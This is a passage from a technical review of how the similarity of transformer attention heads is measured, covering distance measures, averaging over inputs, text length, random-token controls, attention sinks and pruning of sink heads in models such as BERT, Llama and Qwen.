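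$$PC(A, B) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\lVert A_c \rVert_F \, \lVert B_c \rVert_F}$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $A_c^{\top} B_c$, which measure how strongly the clouds line up along each direction after the best rotation. A value of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means none.

Canonical correlation, which allows still more freedom, finds a weighted sum of $A$'s columns and a weighted sum of $B$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of the squared correlations $\rho_k^2$ gives a coefficient between 0 and 1. This coefficient is of little use when applied directly to attention maps, because each map has as many columns as rows, and combining that many columns can match almost any two maps perfectly. Bian and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this, but their canonical-correlation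 distances vary from pair to pair, so they presumably discarded the weakest directions in each map.

These three measures can completely contradict the row-based ones. Suppose that in one head each word of "the cat sat down" attends only to itself, while in another "the" and "cat" attend only to each other, as do "sat" and "down". No word attends to the same token in both heads, so the JS divergence is 1 bit on every row. But within each head every pair of rows is the same distance apart, and one head's cloud of rows is a rotated copy of the other's, so all three coefficients equal 1 and the distance is zero.

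The opposite happens with delimiter-focused heads. If every row of a map is the same, the cloud shrinks to a single point and there is no arrangement to compare. Distance correlation is then 0 by convention, so two identical copies of the idealised delimiter head have the maximum distance of 1, while their JS divergence is 0. In real heads the rows are never quite equal, and the coefficient depends on the small differences between them, whereas row-based measures mostly reflect the large weight on the delimiter.

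### Seven measures on BERT

Bian and colleagues tested how much the choice of distance measure matters in practice, using BERT-base and eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. For each task they took 1,000 random examples from the development set, or all of them if there were fewer, and computed the 144-by-144 distance matrix with seven measures. Four were row-based (JS distance, cosine, Pearson correlation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient) and three compared whole maps (distance correlation, Procrustes and canonical correlation). All were scaled to run from 0 to 1. They repeated the analysis after fine-tuning (further training on one task). For CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, fine-tuning changed the entries of the distance matrices by only 0.035 on average.

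Every measure showed heads in the same or neighbouring layers as more alike than heads in distant layers. Matrices from the row-based measures correlated highly with one another, as did those from the whole-map measures. But the two sets of measures grouped the layers differently. On CoLA, the row-based measures put the first four layers, the middle six and the last two into separate groups, and the last eight layers also formed a larger cluster. The whole-map measures separated the layers less clearly and placed the middle ten close together. JS distance therefore supports a division between layers 4 and 5 that distance correlation does not.

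Bian and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of measure captures, since whole-map measures respond to how the rows of a map vary together. The delimiter heads fit this explanation, because the middle layers' heavy attention to [SEP] should affect the row-based measures much more than the others. Nobody appears to have checked whether this accounts for the different layer groups.

The agreement within each set is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two distance matrices can correlate highly and still lead to different clusters. Papamichalis and Ruane provide a direct test. They compare the JS divergence with the Aitchison distance, a measure from the statistics of proportions that uses ratios between weights:

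$$d_A(p, q) = \sqrt{\sum_j \left( \ln \frac{p_j}{g(p)} - \ln \frac{q_j}{g(q)} \right)^2}$$

Here $g(p)$ is the geometric mean of the weights in $p$. The distance has no upper limit, and zero weights must be replaced with a small value because the logarithm of zero is undefined. With a replacement value of one millionth, the distance is 16.3 for pair A in the table and 0.60 for pair B.

One objection to this distance is that a weight of one millionth can dominate it despite having no noticeable effect on a head's output. Papamichalis and Ruane reply that their claims are about measuring attention, not its effect. They also found that, in the ten models they tested, comparisons involving a weight below one millionth made up at most 4.6% of the squared distance.

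For this test they summarised each head by one average distribution and left out the token most likely to dominate, usually the first. They then clustered the heads with each measure and scored the agreement between the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. These are four of the ten models:

| Model | Rank correlation of distances | Heads with the same nearest neighbour | Agreement of groupings |
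|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.957 | 73% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.978 | 81% | 0.33 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.970 | 81% | 0.87 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.996 | 87% | 0.60 |

The two measures rank the pairs of heads in almost the same order in all four models, but in Llama-3.2-1B they produce clusters that have little in common. A higher correlation does not guarantee better agreement between the clusters either, as the two Pythia models show. Clustering depends mostly on the smallest distances, and a correlation over all pairs reflects little about those. The high correlations that Bian and colleagues found therefore do not show that JS distance and cosine distance would sort BERT's heads into the same clusters.

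Some measures are nearly interchangeable. When Papamichalis and Ruane replaced the JS divergence with the Hellinger distance, every head in every model kept the same nearest neighbour. They explain that for similar distributions the two measures have the same form, apart from a constant factor. The choice between JS and Bhattacharyya therefore matters much less than the choice between either of them and cosine.

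### Matching heads across models

Distances between attention distributions also work across models, provided both models read the same words. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, by Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, compared the layers of six models: two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, another transformer language model. For each head in one layer, the researchers looked for the most similar head in the other layer, and then averaged these best matches:

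$$\text{sim}(l, l') = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h \in l} \max_{h' \in l'} \text{Sim}(h, h')$$

$H$ is the number of heads in layer $l$. Three measures were tried for $\text{Sim}$: the Frobenius norm for each sentence, the Pearson correlation for each word and the JS divergence for each word. For the Frobenius norm and the JS divergence, smaller values mean more similar heads, so the best match is the head with the smallest value. A layer scores well if it contains one good counterpart to each head, and several heads may share the same counterpart. The score also tends to improve with the number of candidates, which slightly favors layers with 16 heads over layers with 12.

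As an alternative, they compared the full set of heads in one layer with the full set in another, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They arranged each layer's attention weights in a table with one row per pair of words and one column per head, subtracted each column's average, and computed

$$CKA(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

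This runs from 0 to 1. The measures mostly gave the same overall pattern, with layers resembling other layers of the same model or model family, but matching by JS divergence showed more similarity between unrelated models than CKA did. Wu and colleagues conclude that different models contain individual heads that behave alike, but that their sets of heads differ as a whole.

Best matches can also reveal a similarity that averages hide. In a further comparison that included fine-tuned versions of BERT and XLNet, many higher layers contained a head very similar to one in the first layer. A single such match would barely change an average over all pairs of heads, so the early and late layers would look far apart.

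### Does dropout make heads alike?

Bian and colleagues also tested Clark and colleagues' guess that dropout makes heads similar. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia articles, varying the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 inside the attention heads, in the layers that combine the heads' outputs, or in both. They kept any rate they did not vary at BERT's default of 0.1. For each model, they averaged the distance over all pairs of heads and 1,000 test sentences.

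With distance correlation, the average distance fell almost steadily as the dropout rate increased, so more dropout meant more redundancy. With JS distance, the average fell until the rate reached 0.2, then rose, and fell sharply at the highest rates. Redundancy therefore rose, fell and rose again, which Bian and colleagues describe as an "N" shape. Between rates of about 0.2 and 0.7, the two measures support opposite conclusions about how dropout affects redundancy in the same models.

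The disagreement weakens Clark and colleagues' suggestion less than it first appears to, because both measures show heads becoming more alike as dropout increases from 0 to 0.2, the range that includes BERT's own setting. JS distance also changes little, with averages of roughly 0.56 to 0.61 across the whole experiment. A model that loses 70% or more of its connections at every training step may learn very little, and its heads could be similar for that reason alone.

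Clark and colleagues pointed to dropout on the attention weights, but the experiment counts against that detail of their suggestion. Under both measures, changing the dropout rate inside the heads had less effect than changing it in the layers that combine their outputs.

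## Choosing the inputs and averaging over them

To get a single distance between two heads, a researcher has to choose a set of texts and combine thousands of comparisons. Both steps affect which heads are close together in the distance matrix.

### The order of averaging

Suppose head 1 attends to the previous token throughout text A and to the final delimiter throughout text B, while head 2 does the reverse. Two numbers can summarise each head: the share of its attention that goes to the previous token and the share that goes to the delimiter. (This ignores the first token, which has no predecessor.)

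| | Text A (previous, delimiter) | Text B (previous, delimiter) | Average profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| **Head 2** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| **JS divergence** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging each head's attention over the two texts before comparing the heads gives a distance of 0. Measuring the distance on each token and then averaging gives 1 bit, the largest possible value, because the two heads never attend to the same token.

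Averaging each head's attention distributions before comparing heads can hide differences between them. With the JS divergence, it can't exaggerate those differences, because the divergence between two averaged distributions is never larger than the average of the separate divergences. The JS distance, which is the square root of the divergence, can be larger after averaging. For example, suppose two heads attend to different targets on one token and to the same third target on another. Their distances on the two tokens are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the distance between their averaged distributions is 0.71.

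Clark and colleagues and Bian and colleagues measured distances between heads before averaging over inputs. Papamichalis and Ruane averaged first in their clustering test. Averaging first needs less storage because it leaves only one profile per head, and it works even if the two heads were run on different texts.

Averaging attention maps over many inputs suits positional heads best. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) averages the maps of Qwen2.5-7B, an open GPT-like model, over prompts from a collection of long-text tasks. Some of the averaged maps still show sharp diagonal lines, because those heads attend at the same distance in every text. The distances include 0, 1 and 2 tokens, and some exceed 500. A head that links objects to their verbs would leave no such line, since the verb may be one token back in one sentence and five in the next. Its averaged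 map would look like that of a head that attends broadly, as would the averaged maps of heads that track other grammatical relations.

Researchers who average distances have to decide how much each text counts. Clark and colleagues' formula gives every token the same weight, so long texts count for more. Bian and colleagues average over the tokens of each text and then over the texts, so every text counts equally. If two heads are 0.1 apart on a 5-token text and 0.5 apart on a 45-token text, the first method gives 0.46 and the second 0.30.

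### What an average hides

An average distance of 0.4 can mean that two heads differ moderately on every token, or that they have identical distributions on 60% of the tokens and no overlap on the other 40%. In the second case, the heads may share a default behaviour, such as attending to a delimiter, but have different functions when active.

In *RealFormer*, He, Ravula and colleagues (2020) plotted the whole distribution of JS divergences across tokens instead of a single number. RealFormer is a transformer variant in which each head adds the raw attention scores of the same-numbered head in the previous layer to its own before the softmax. To compare these pairs of heads, the researchers ran a RealFormer version of BERT-base on 8,192 held-out examples. For each of the 132 pairs, they computed the JS divergence at every token and drew a violin plot, which is wider at values that more tokens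 share. Two heads that differ moderately on every token produce one bulge in the middle, while two heads that are similar on some tokens and very different on others produce a bulge at each end.

The researchers also coloured each plot by its median, with one colour for medians below 0.25 and another for medians above 0.75. The colour alone can mislead. If two heads agree on 60% of the tokens and have no overlap on the rest, their median is 0, so their plot would have the same colour as the plot for two identical heads and would differ only in shape.

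The divergences were much lower in RealFormer than in ordinary BERT, especially in the middle layers. He and colleagues point out that ordinary BERT is only a rough reference because its heads are numbered arbitrarily. Reordering a layer's heads, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so pairing head 3 of one layer with head 3 of the next is random in ordinary BERT. The comparison shows that RealFormer's same-numbered heads are more alike than random pairs, but comparing whole layers would require finding the best match for each head.

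Averaging also dilutes functions that apply to few tokens. If two heads attend to the same delimiter on 98% of the tokens and track different grammatical relations on the other 2%, their average divergence is at most 0.02. In a distance matrix, their attention maps would look nearly identical.

### How many texts

An average over few texts is also less reliable. Suppose the distance between two heads varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical error of the average is then 0.022 with 20 texts, 0.010 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. Clark et al. and Bian et al. both used 1,000 texts. Adding texts helps more than using longer ones, because the tokens in one text share a topic and style.

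Bayat Makou and colleagues assigned roles to the heads of their Pythia models from average attention statistics, such as the attention to the previous token or to the first one. When they drew a new set of inputs, 77% to 87% of the heads kept their role. Some of the heads that changed role presumably lie close to a cut-off between two roles. A distance matrix has no cut-offs, but any grouping based on it has borders, and heads near a border can also switch groups when the inputs change.

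### How text length changes distances

Causal masking makes the first row of the attention map the same for every head, so at most $n - 1$ rows can differ in a text of $n$ tokens. The average JS divergence over the rows therefore cannot exceed $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.80 for 5 tokens and 0.98 for 50.

Common pairs of heads can be affected even more. For example, a head that always attends to the first token and one that always attends to the previous token also agree on the second row, where the previous token is the first one. Length matters even without masking. When one head spreads its attention evenly and another puts all of it on a delimiter, their overlap on the delimiter shrinks as the text grows.

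| | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible average divergence, causal masking | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| First-token head and previous-token head, causal masking | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Broad head and delimiter head, no masking | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The shared first row causes few problems within a single distance matrix. If all the texts have the same length, it shrinks every distance by the same factor and leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged. It causes errors when a researcher compares matrices from short and long texts, or applies a fixed threshold to both. For example, a rule that groups all heads less than 0.65 apart would put the first-token head and the previous-token head together on 5-token texts but separate them on 50-token texts. Leaving out the first row removes part of the problem, and using texts of equal length removes the rest.

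### Matching heads between retrained models

Length mattered when Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, whether a GPT-like model develops the same heads when retrained from a different random starting point. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small designs, which had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward parts or none, and one of two training algorithms. They also included five copies of each of two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2-small, for a total of 1,210 models.

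For a head $h$ in one copy, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy:

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{c} \max_{h' \in c} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p), A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $c$ runs over the other copies, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $A_h(p)$ is the flattened attention map of head $h$ for prompt $p$. The researchers average over the prompts before choosing the best match, so a single head has to match well across all of them. Choosing the best match separately for each prompt would give a score at least as high, since the best match could be a different head each time.

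Most results come from 100 prompts that ChatGPT wrote in many genres, from recipes to the beginnings of computer programs. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In most designs with more than two layers, the least stable layer came after the most stable one. In the deeper designs, the least stable layer was near the middle. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth.

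Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single model and found that they were most similar in early and late layers and most distinct in middle layers. This partly explains the matching result. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same map, any of them is a good match for any other, so a high score doesn't require each head to have its own counterpart in the retrained model. Using their whole-map measures, Bian and colleagues similarly found that heads of the same layer in BERT were especially close in the first and last layers.

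The training algorithm also affected how well heads matched. In the deeper models, heads matched much better with AdamW, which continually shrinks the weights during training, than with plain Adam, even though the models predicted text about equally well.

To study the effect of prompt length, the researchers took 20 texts of 50 words and cut them to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 words. They report the lengths as tokens, but their instructions for generating the texts use words separated by spaces. The matching scores fell sharply as the prompts grew, especially in the middle layers. The researchers attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens in longer prompts, which make retrained models agree less.

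Causal masking would produce some of this fall even if the models behaved no differently on long prompts. The first row, which is the same for every head, contributes exactly 1 to the dot product of two flattened maps, and each map has a norm of at most $\sqrt{n}$. The cosine similarity of any two heads is therefore at least $1/n$, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. The first row has more influence when heads are broad, because evenly spread rows have smaller norms. For a perfectly broad head, the first row accounts for 44% of the map's squared norm with 5 tokens and 22% with 50.

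Because of masking, cutting off the end of a text leaves the earlier rows unchanged, so the map for the 5-word prompt is the top left corner of the map for the 50-word prompt. Agreement falls on longer prompts because the added rows agree less than the first few. Retrained models may diverge on these rows because the interactions are more variable, as Bali and colleagues suggest, or because each row covers more tokens and so can differ in more ways.

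The larger fall in the middle layers is consistent with both explanations. Heads that already match almost perfectly gain little from a shared first row, so masking would also have its largest effect where heads match poorly. A better test would score each row separately and compare each score with that of randomly paired heads on the same row.

### Different tasks and fine-tuning

Apart from its length, the kind of text seems to have little effect on the distance matrix. Bian and colleagues correlated the matrices from their eight GLUE tasks with one another and found high correlations for all pairs of tasks and all seven distance measures. The correlations were highest between tasks of the same type, such as the two that use single sentences or the three that involve judging whether one text follows from another. Format may explain part of this pattern, since a single sentence has one [SEP]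 and a pair has two. It can't explain all of it, because the paraphrase tasks also use pairs but still formed their own group.

Fine-tuning also changed the matrix little. The average change for CoLA was only 0.035, and the matrices before and after fine-tuning were highly correlated for all eight tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each task for three passes through the data, a short run compared with BERT's original training.

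An average change of 0.035 can hide larger changes in a few pairs. If 90% of the pairs changed by 0.02 and the other 10% by 0.17, the average would be the same. The average also does not show whether the closest pairs, which matter most for clustering, are among those that changed more.

In a GPT-like model, the similarity between layers is also stable across inputs. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) compared attention between layers of Llama-3-8B on questions about everyday physics and on school mathematics problems. The pattern was alike for both, and the paper calls it an inherent property of the model. The similarity fell when the researchers compared individual heads directly and recovered when they matched each head with its closest counterpart, as expected if head numbering is arbitrary.

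Individual attention maps are much less stable. *VSPrefill* (Chen, 2026) shows that a head in Qwen3-4B produces visibly different maps for different prompts. *FlexPrefill* (2025), a method for speeding up the reading of long inputs, likewise finds that the share of a map the model can skip varies with the sample and grows with input length. But *VSPrefill* also finds that heads in the same key-value group, which share their keys and values, have very similar maps, so some heads can remain similar to one another even as their maps change from prompt to prompt. This does not hold for every grouping, since in CHAI, a method that lets similar heads share attention maps, the members of a group change with the prompt.

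### Random tokens

Feeding a model meaningless text tests how much the distance matrix depends on meaning. Bian and colleagues ran 1,000 random token sequences of various lengths through BERT-base. The resulting matrices correlated highly with those from the real tasks under all seven measures.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They collected attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of GPT-like models for code, as it completed Java programs, and grouped the maps with the help of an image model. The maps contained diagonal lines, vertical lines and square blocks at various scales. When they gave the models 256 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, few recognisable structures remained. One map resembled a familiar diagonal pattern, but the square blocks were gone,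 and the researchers suggest that such blocks indicate meaningful computation.

Bian and colleagues attribute their own result to [CLS] and [SEP], which take most of the attention in some heads regardless of the surrounding words. This explanation works only if the random sequences also contained these tokens, which the paper does not state. The Java inputs for StarCoder2 had markers around the passage to fill in, and the random inputs may have lacked them.

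However, missing markers can't fully explain the result for StarCoder2, because GPT-like models can use the first token in much the same way as BERT uses [SEP]. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) studied attention sinks, tokens that receive much of a head's attention regardless of the text. The first token remained a sink when the input consisted of random tokens, and the subject matter of real text made almost no difference. In Mistral and Llama models, the sink disappeared only when the input was a single repeated token, which gives every position the same internal vector. StarCoder2 may well have kept its sinks on random tokens even though its more elaborate patterns vanished.

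Differences in architecture are another possible explanation, but positional patterns survive random input in GPT-like models as well. Cheng and colleagues found that heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that attend at a fixed distance continue to do so on random prompts. These models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its query and key, through angles that grow with the position. In the heads concerned, the queries of all tokens point in almost the same direction before the rotation, and so do the keys. The score of token $i$ for token $j$ is then approximately

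$$\text{score}(i, j) = \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l (i - j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

where the $\theta_l$ are fixed rotation speeds, and the strengths $A_l$ and shifts $\varphi_l$ are nearly the same for all tokens. The words hardly enter into the formula. What remains is a sum of waves that depends on the distance $i - j$ and peaks at one particular distance. The diagonal pattern that survived in StarCoder2 fits this account. The square blocks probably depend on features of real code, such as nested brackets and repeated names, which random tokens lack.

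The most convincing explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. A distance matrix contains the differences between heads, while Katzy and colleagues looked at the shapes of individual maps. Suppose two heads link each closing bracket in a program to its opening bracket, and a third always attends to the previous token. On random tokens, the first two have no brackets to match, so both attend to the first token instead. Their maps have changed completely, but the distance between them is still close to 0, and both are still far from the third head.

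This would not work for every pair. Two heads with different functions on real text would move close together if both instead attended mostly to the first token, and many such pairs would lower the correlation between the matrices. BERT may have too few of these pairs to matter. Most of its specialised heads may also already give so much of their attention to delimiters on real text that losing their function changes little.

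The standards of evidence also differ. A correlation over 10,296 pairs can stay high even when individual heads change a lot. Katzy and colleagues judged the maps by eye and illustrated the random inputs with five examples. Computing two distance matrices for StarCoder2, one on Java and one on random tokens, would show whether the results conflict.

If Bian and colleagues' result holds, it limits what clusters of BERT's heads can show about language. Random tokens have no grammar, so if replacing real sentences with them barely changes the distance matrix, the matrix must mostly reflect position, delimiters and how widely heads spread their attention.

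### Which inputs suit which question

Ordinary text in the format of the model's training data suits a general description of the model. For BERT, this means including [CLS] and [SEP]. A thousand texts of the same length give stable averages. Computing the matrix separately for two halves of the sample shows whether the groups depend on the choice of texts.

Someone who wants to save computation by letting heads share attention maps needs texts from the intended use, at the lengths the model will read. Short prompts can make heads of a GPT-like model look more alike than they are on long documents. The researcher should check the tokens on which heads agree least as well as the average, since two heads that agree on 95% of the tokens may differ on those that determine the answer.

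To study a particular function, it is better to choose inputs that involve it and average only over the tokens where it applies. For a head that links objects to verbs, those tokens are the objects in a parsed text. Averaging over all tokens would mostly measure what the head does on tokens that aren't objects.

Random tokens are most useful as a control. If two heads are close on real text and equally close on random tokens, their similarity probably has little to do with meaning. Pairs whose distance differs between real text and random tokens are better candidates for having a shared or separate role in processing language. Random sequences are also useful when the task is not yet known, which is why Bian and colleagues used them to choose which heads to remove before fine-tuning.

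## How attention to delimiters and first tokens makes heads look alike

Delimiters are probably why random tokens barely changed BERT's distance matrix. If two heads both attend heavily to the same token, the distance between them has to be small, even if they have nothing else in common.

### A limit on the distance

Suppose two heads each give at least a share $s$ of their attention to the same token. One can then split each distribution into two parts:

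$$p = s\,e + (1-s)\,p', \qquad q = s\,e + (1-s)\,q'$$

Here $e$ puts all its weight on the shared token, and $p'$ and $q'$ describe what the heads do with the rest. As with averages, the JS divergence between two mixtures is never larger than the same mixture of the separate divergences. Therefore

$$JS(p, q) \le s\,JS(e, e) + (1-s)\,JS(p', q') \le 1 - s$$

The first divergence is 0 because it compares a distribution with itself, and the second is at most 1 bit. So two heads that both give 90% of their attention to [SEP] are at most 0.1 bits apart, however they distribute the other 10%.

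This limit applies to a single attending token. It is weaker when only the averages over many tokens are known, because one head may attend to the shared token exactly where the other doesn't. Two heads that each give the shared token an average share $s$ can be up to $2(1-s)$ bits apart. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 goes to the first token of the sentence, and that some heads give it more than 97% on average. Any two of those heads are at most 0.06 bits apart.

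Attention to delimiters makes two heads look alike only when both favour the same token, not just the same kind of token. In a BERT input with two [SEP] tokens, a head that attends only to the first is 1 bit away from a head that attends only to the second. Adding the two [SEP] columns of each attention matrix together before comparing the heads removes this difference.

The distributions (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0) from the comparison of distance measures reach the limit of 0.1 bits. If the first number is the weight on [SEP], the heads look like near-duplicates. Dropping [SEP] and dividing the remaining weights by 0.1, so that they sum to 1 again, gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their divergence is 1 bit, the largest possible value. Whenever two heads give the same share $s$ to the dropped token, this step multiplies their divergence by $1/(1-s)$, which is 10 for a share of 90%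 and 100 for a share of 99%.

Both results are correct descriptions of the weights. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the attention to [SEP] has any effect on the model.

### Evidence that attention to [SEP] has little effect

Clark and colleagues tested their "no-op" explanation with gradients, which measure how fast BERT's error in filling in blanked-out words changes as each attention weight changes. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small, so slightly changing it barely affects the error. This supports their explanation, as does the direct-object head 8-10, which attends mostly to [SEP] from words other than nouns.

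They also found evidence against another explanation, that [SEP] collects a summary of its passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads should attend broadly over the passage from [SEP], but more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

However, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Moving 90% of a head's attention from [SEP] to ordinary words is a large change that would add those words' value vectors to the head's output. The gradients therefore don't show that the head could attend to anything else without harm.

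Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a head can give [SEP] so much attention and take so little from it. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy from the token:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token $j$ after the head has applied its value and output matrices. On 992 of the Wikipedia segments from the 2019 study, the product of attention weight and vector length was generally small for [SEP], because the heads that attend to [SEP] most tend to produce the shortest vectors for it. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

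If the copied vector were exactly zero, the head's mixture of values would be

$$o_i = (1 - \alpha_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j$$

where the $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form for GPT-like models, with the first token as the sink. The sink's share works like a volume control. In the example, both heads run at 10% of full volume and copy from different tokens. They are different heads, but on this token neither of them does much.

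### First-token sinks in current models

GPT-like models similarly concentrate attention on the first token. In LLaMA and other widely used models, it often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of the heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The survey defines a "sink" as a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little information, so an informative noun that many words attend to would not count.

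Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied how sinks develop by training a one-layer, one-head transformer on an artificial language of 64 characters. For most characters, the next character was drawn with fixed probabilities that depended only on the current one. Three characters were triggers, and the character after a trigger was a copy of the one before it. The head learned to attend to the preceding character on triggers. On all other characters, the feed-forward part could predict the next character by itself, and the head attended to a start token whose value had become very small.

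Softmax explains this result because it forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something, and attending to a token with a small value vector changes the head's output least. Guo and colleagues show that, during training, attention moves towards the token with the smallest value vector, and this attention shrinks the vector further. When they replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the sink did not form. They found the same joint development in saved training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, although they tracked it on only one short prompt.

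Some designs add a learned attention sink that isn't a token of the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which the learned sink became the main sink in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final model omits the learned sink. When comparing heads in a model that has one, an analyst has to give the sink its own column in the attention map, because otherwise the rows don't sum to 1.

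### Removing sink heads

If attention to the first token means that a head is idle, deleting the heads that attend to it most should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, among other models. For a text of $T$ tokens, they scored each head by the average attention it gives to the first token:

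$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha_{t,0}$$

The scores were computed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and accuracy was measured on the same test after removing one head at a time. In all three models, removing a high-scoring head barely changed accuracy. Removing a low-scoring head had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most clearly in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads. High scores were concentrated in the deeper layers. Llama-3.1-8B also had some high scores in its early layers, where removing heads occasionally lowered accuracy.

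The researchers next removed many heads at once, starting with the highest scores but sparing the first and last layers. They set the heads' slices of the output matrix to zero and didn't retrain the model. These are the results at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, before and after removal:

| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
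| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 | 0.392 → 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.669 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 0.491 → 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 | 0.861 → 0.317 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On the multiple-choice tests, the models lost less than one percentage point. Two standard criteria did worse on Gemma-3-4B. Selecting heads by the size of their weights reduced the average to 0.543, and selecting them by the size of both their weights and inputs gave 0.594. The sink score selected largely different heads from either criterion. At a ratio of 25%, Gemma-3-4B still averaged 0.624, but its perplexity rose to 16.0.

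The maths results are much less encouraging. Gemma-3-4B lost a third of its accuracy and Qwen3-4B almost two thirds, though both still did better than under the two standard criteria. One possible reason is that the removed heads are idle on multiple-choice questions but active in multi-step arithmetic. Another is that small errors may build up over the many tokens of a maths answer, whereas a multiple-choice answer needs only one decision. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Computing the sink scores on maths problems too would show whether the removed heads are active there.

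Sok and colleagues define a sink head as one with a high score whose removal has almost no effect, so sink heads are harmless to remove by definition. Their empirical finding is that the score alone predicts the effect of removal fairly well in deep layers.

A head in which every token attends to itself brings in nothing from other tokens, but it can still change each token's vector by applying its value and output matrices to it. Their suggestion that such heads may also be idle therefore doesn't follow.

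### Idle heads that don't attend to the first token

A head can be idle without a sink at the first token. It may spread its attention over several tokens with small values, or all of its values may be small. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compared 12 scores for finding such heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers set the outputs of the selected heads to zero for each input and looked for the largest share of heads they could remove this way while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

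That share averaged 4.6% of heads when the score was average attention to the first token, and 12.2% with the best of the other 11 scores. Choosing the best of 11 for each model inflates the second figure, but a single score, the average length of a head's output vectors divided by the average for its layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models. The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models, where the share was at most 2.1% with first-token attention and between 8% and 21% with the output-length score.

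Using first-token attention to select heads, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could disable 8.6% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B within the 1% margin. This is consistent with the result of Sok and colleagues, where a removal ratio of 12.5% lowered the same model's MMLU score by about two percentage points. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues select heads separately for each input, so their figures don't show that the same heads could be permanently removed.

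First-token attention also varies a good deal with the text. Selecting 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model required a threshold of 7.7% of attention on MMLU and 26.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Most of the selected heads were in late layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. With the output score, the thresholds were nearly the same on both tests, and the selected heads were in similar layers. A group of heads with a common first-token sink may therefore contain both idle and active heads, and its membership may depend on the sample.

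### Ways to correct the distances

The simplest remedy is to drop the sink and rescale the other weights. Papamichalis and Ruane, for instance, left out the dominant token in their clustering test. Rescaling gives a row with 99.9% of its attention on the sink as much influence as a row with 10%, even though the first row's remaining weights may be little more than noise. It also hides how much attention each head gives to tokens other than the sink. If one head attends (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and another (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), dropping the first token and rescaling makes them identical, although the second head gives the second token five times as much weight.

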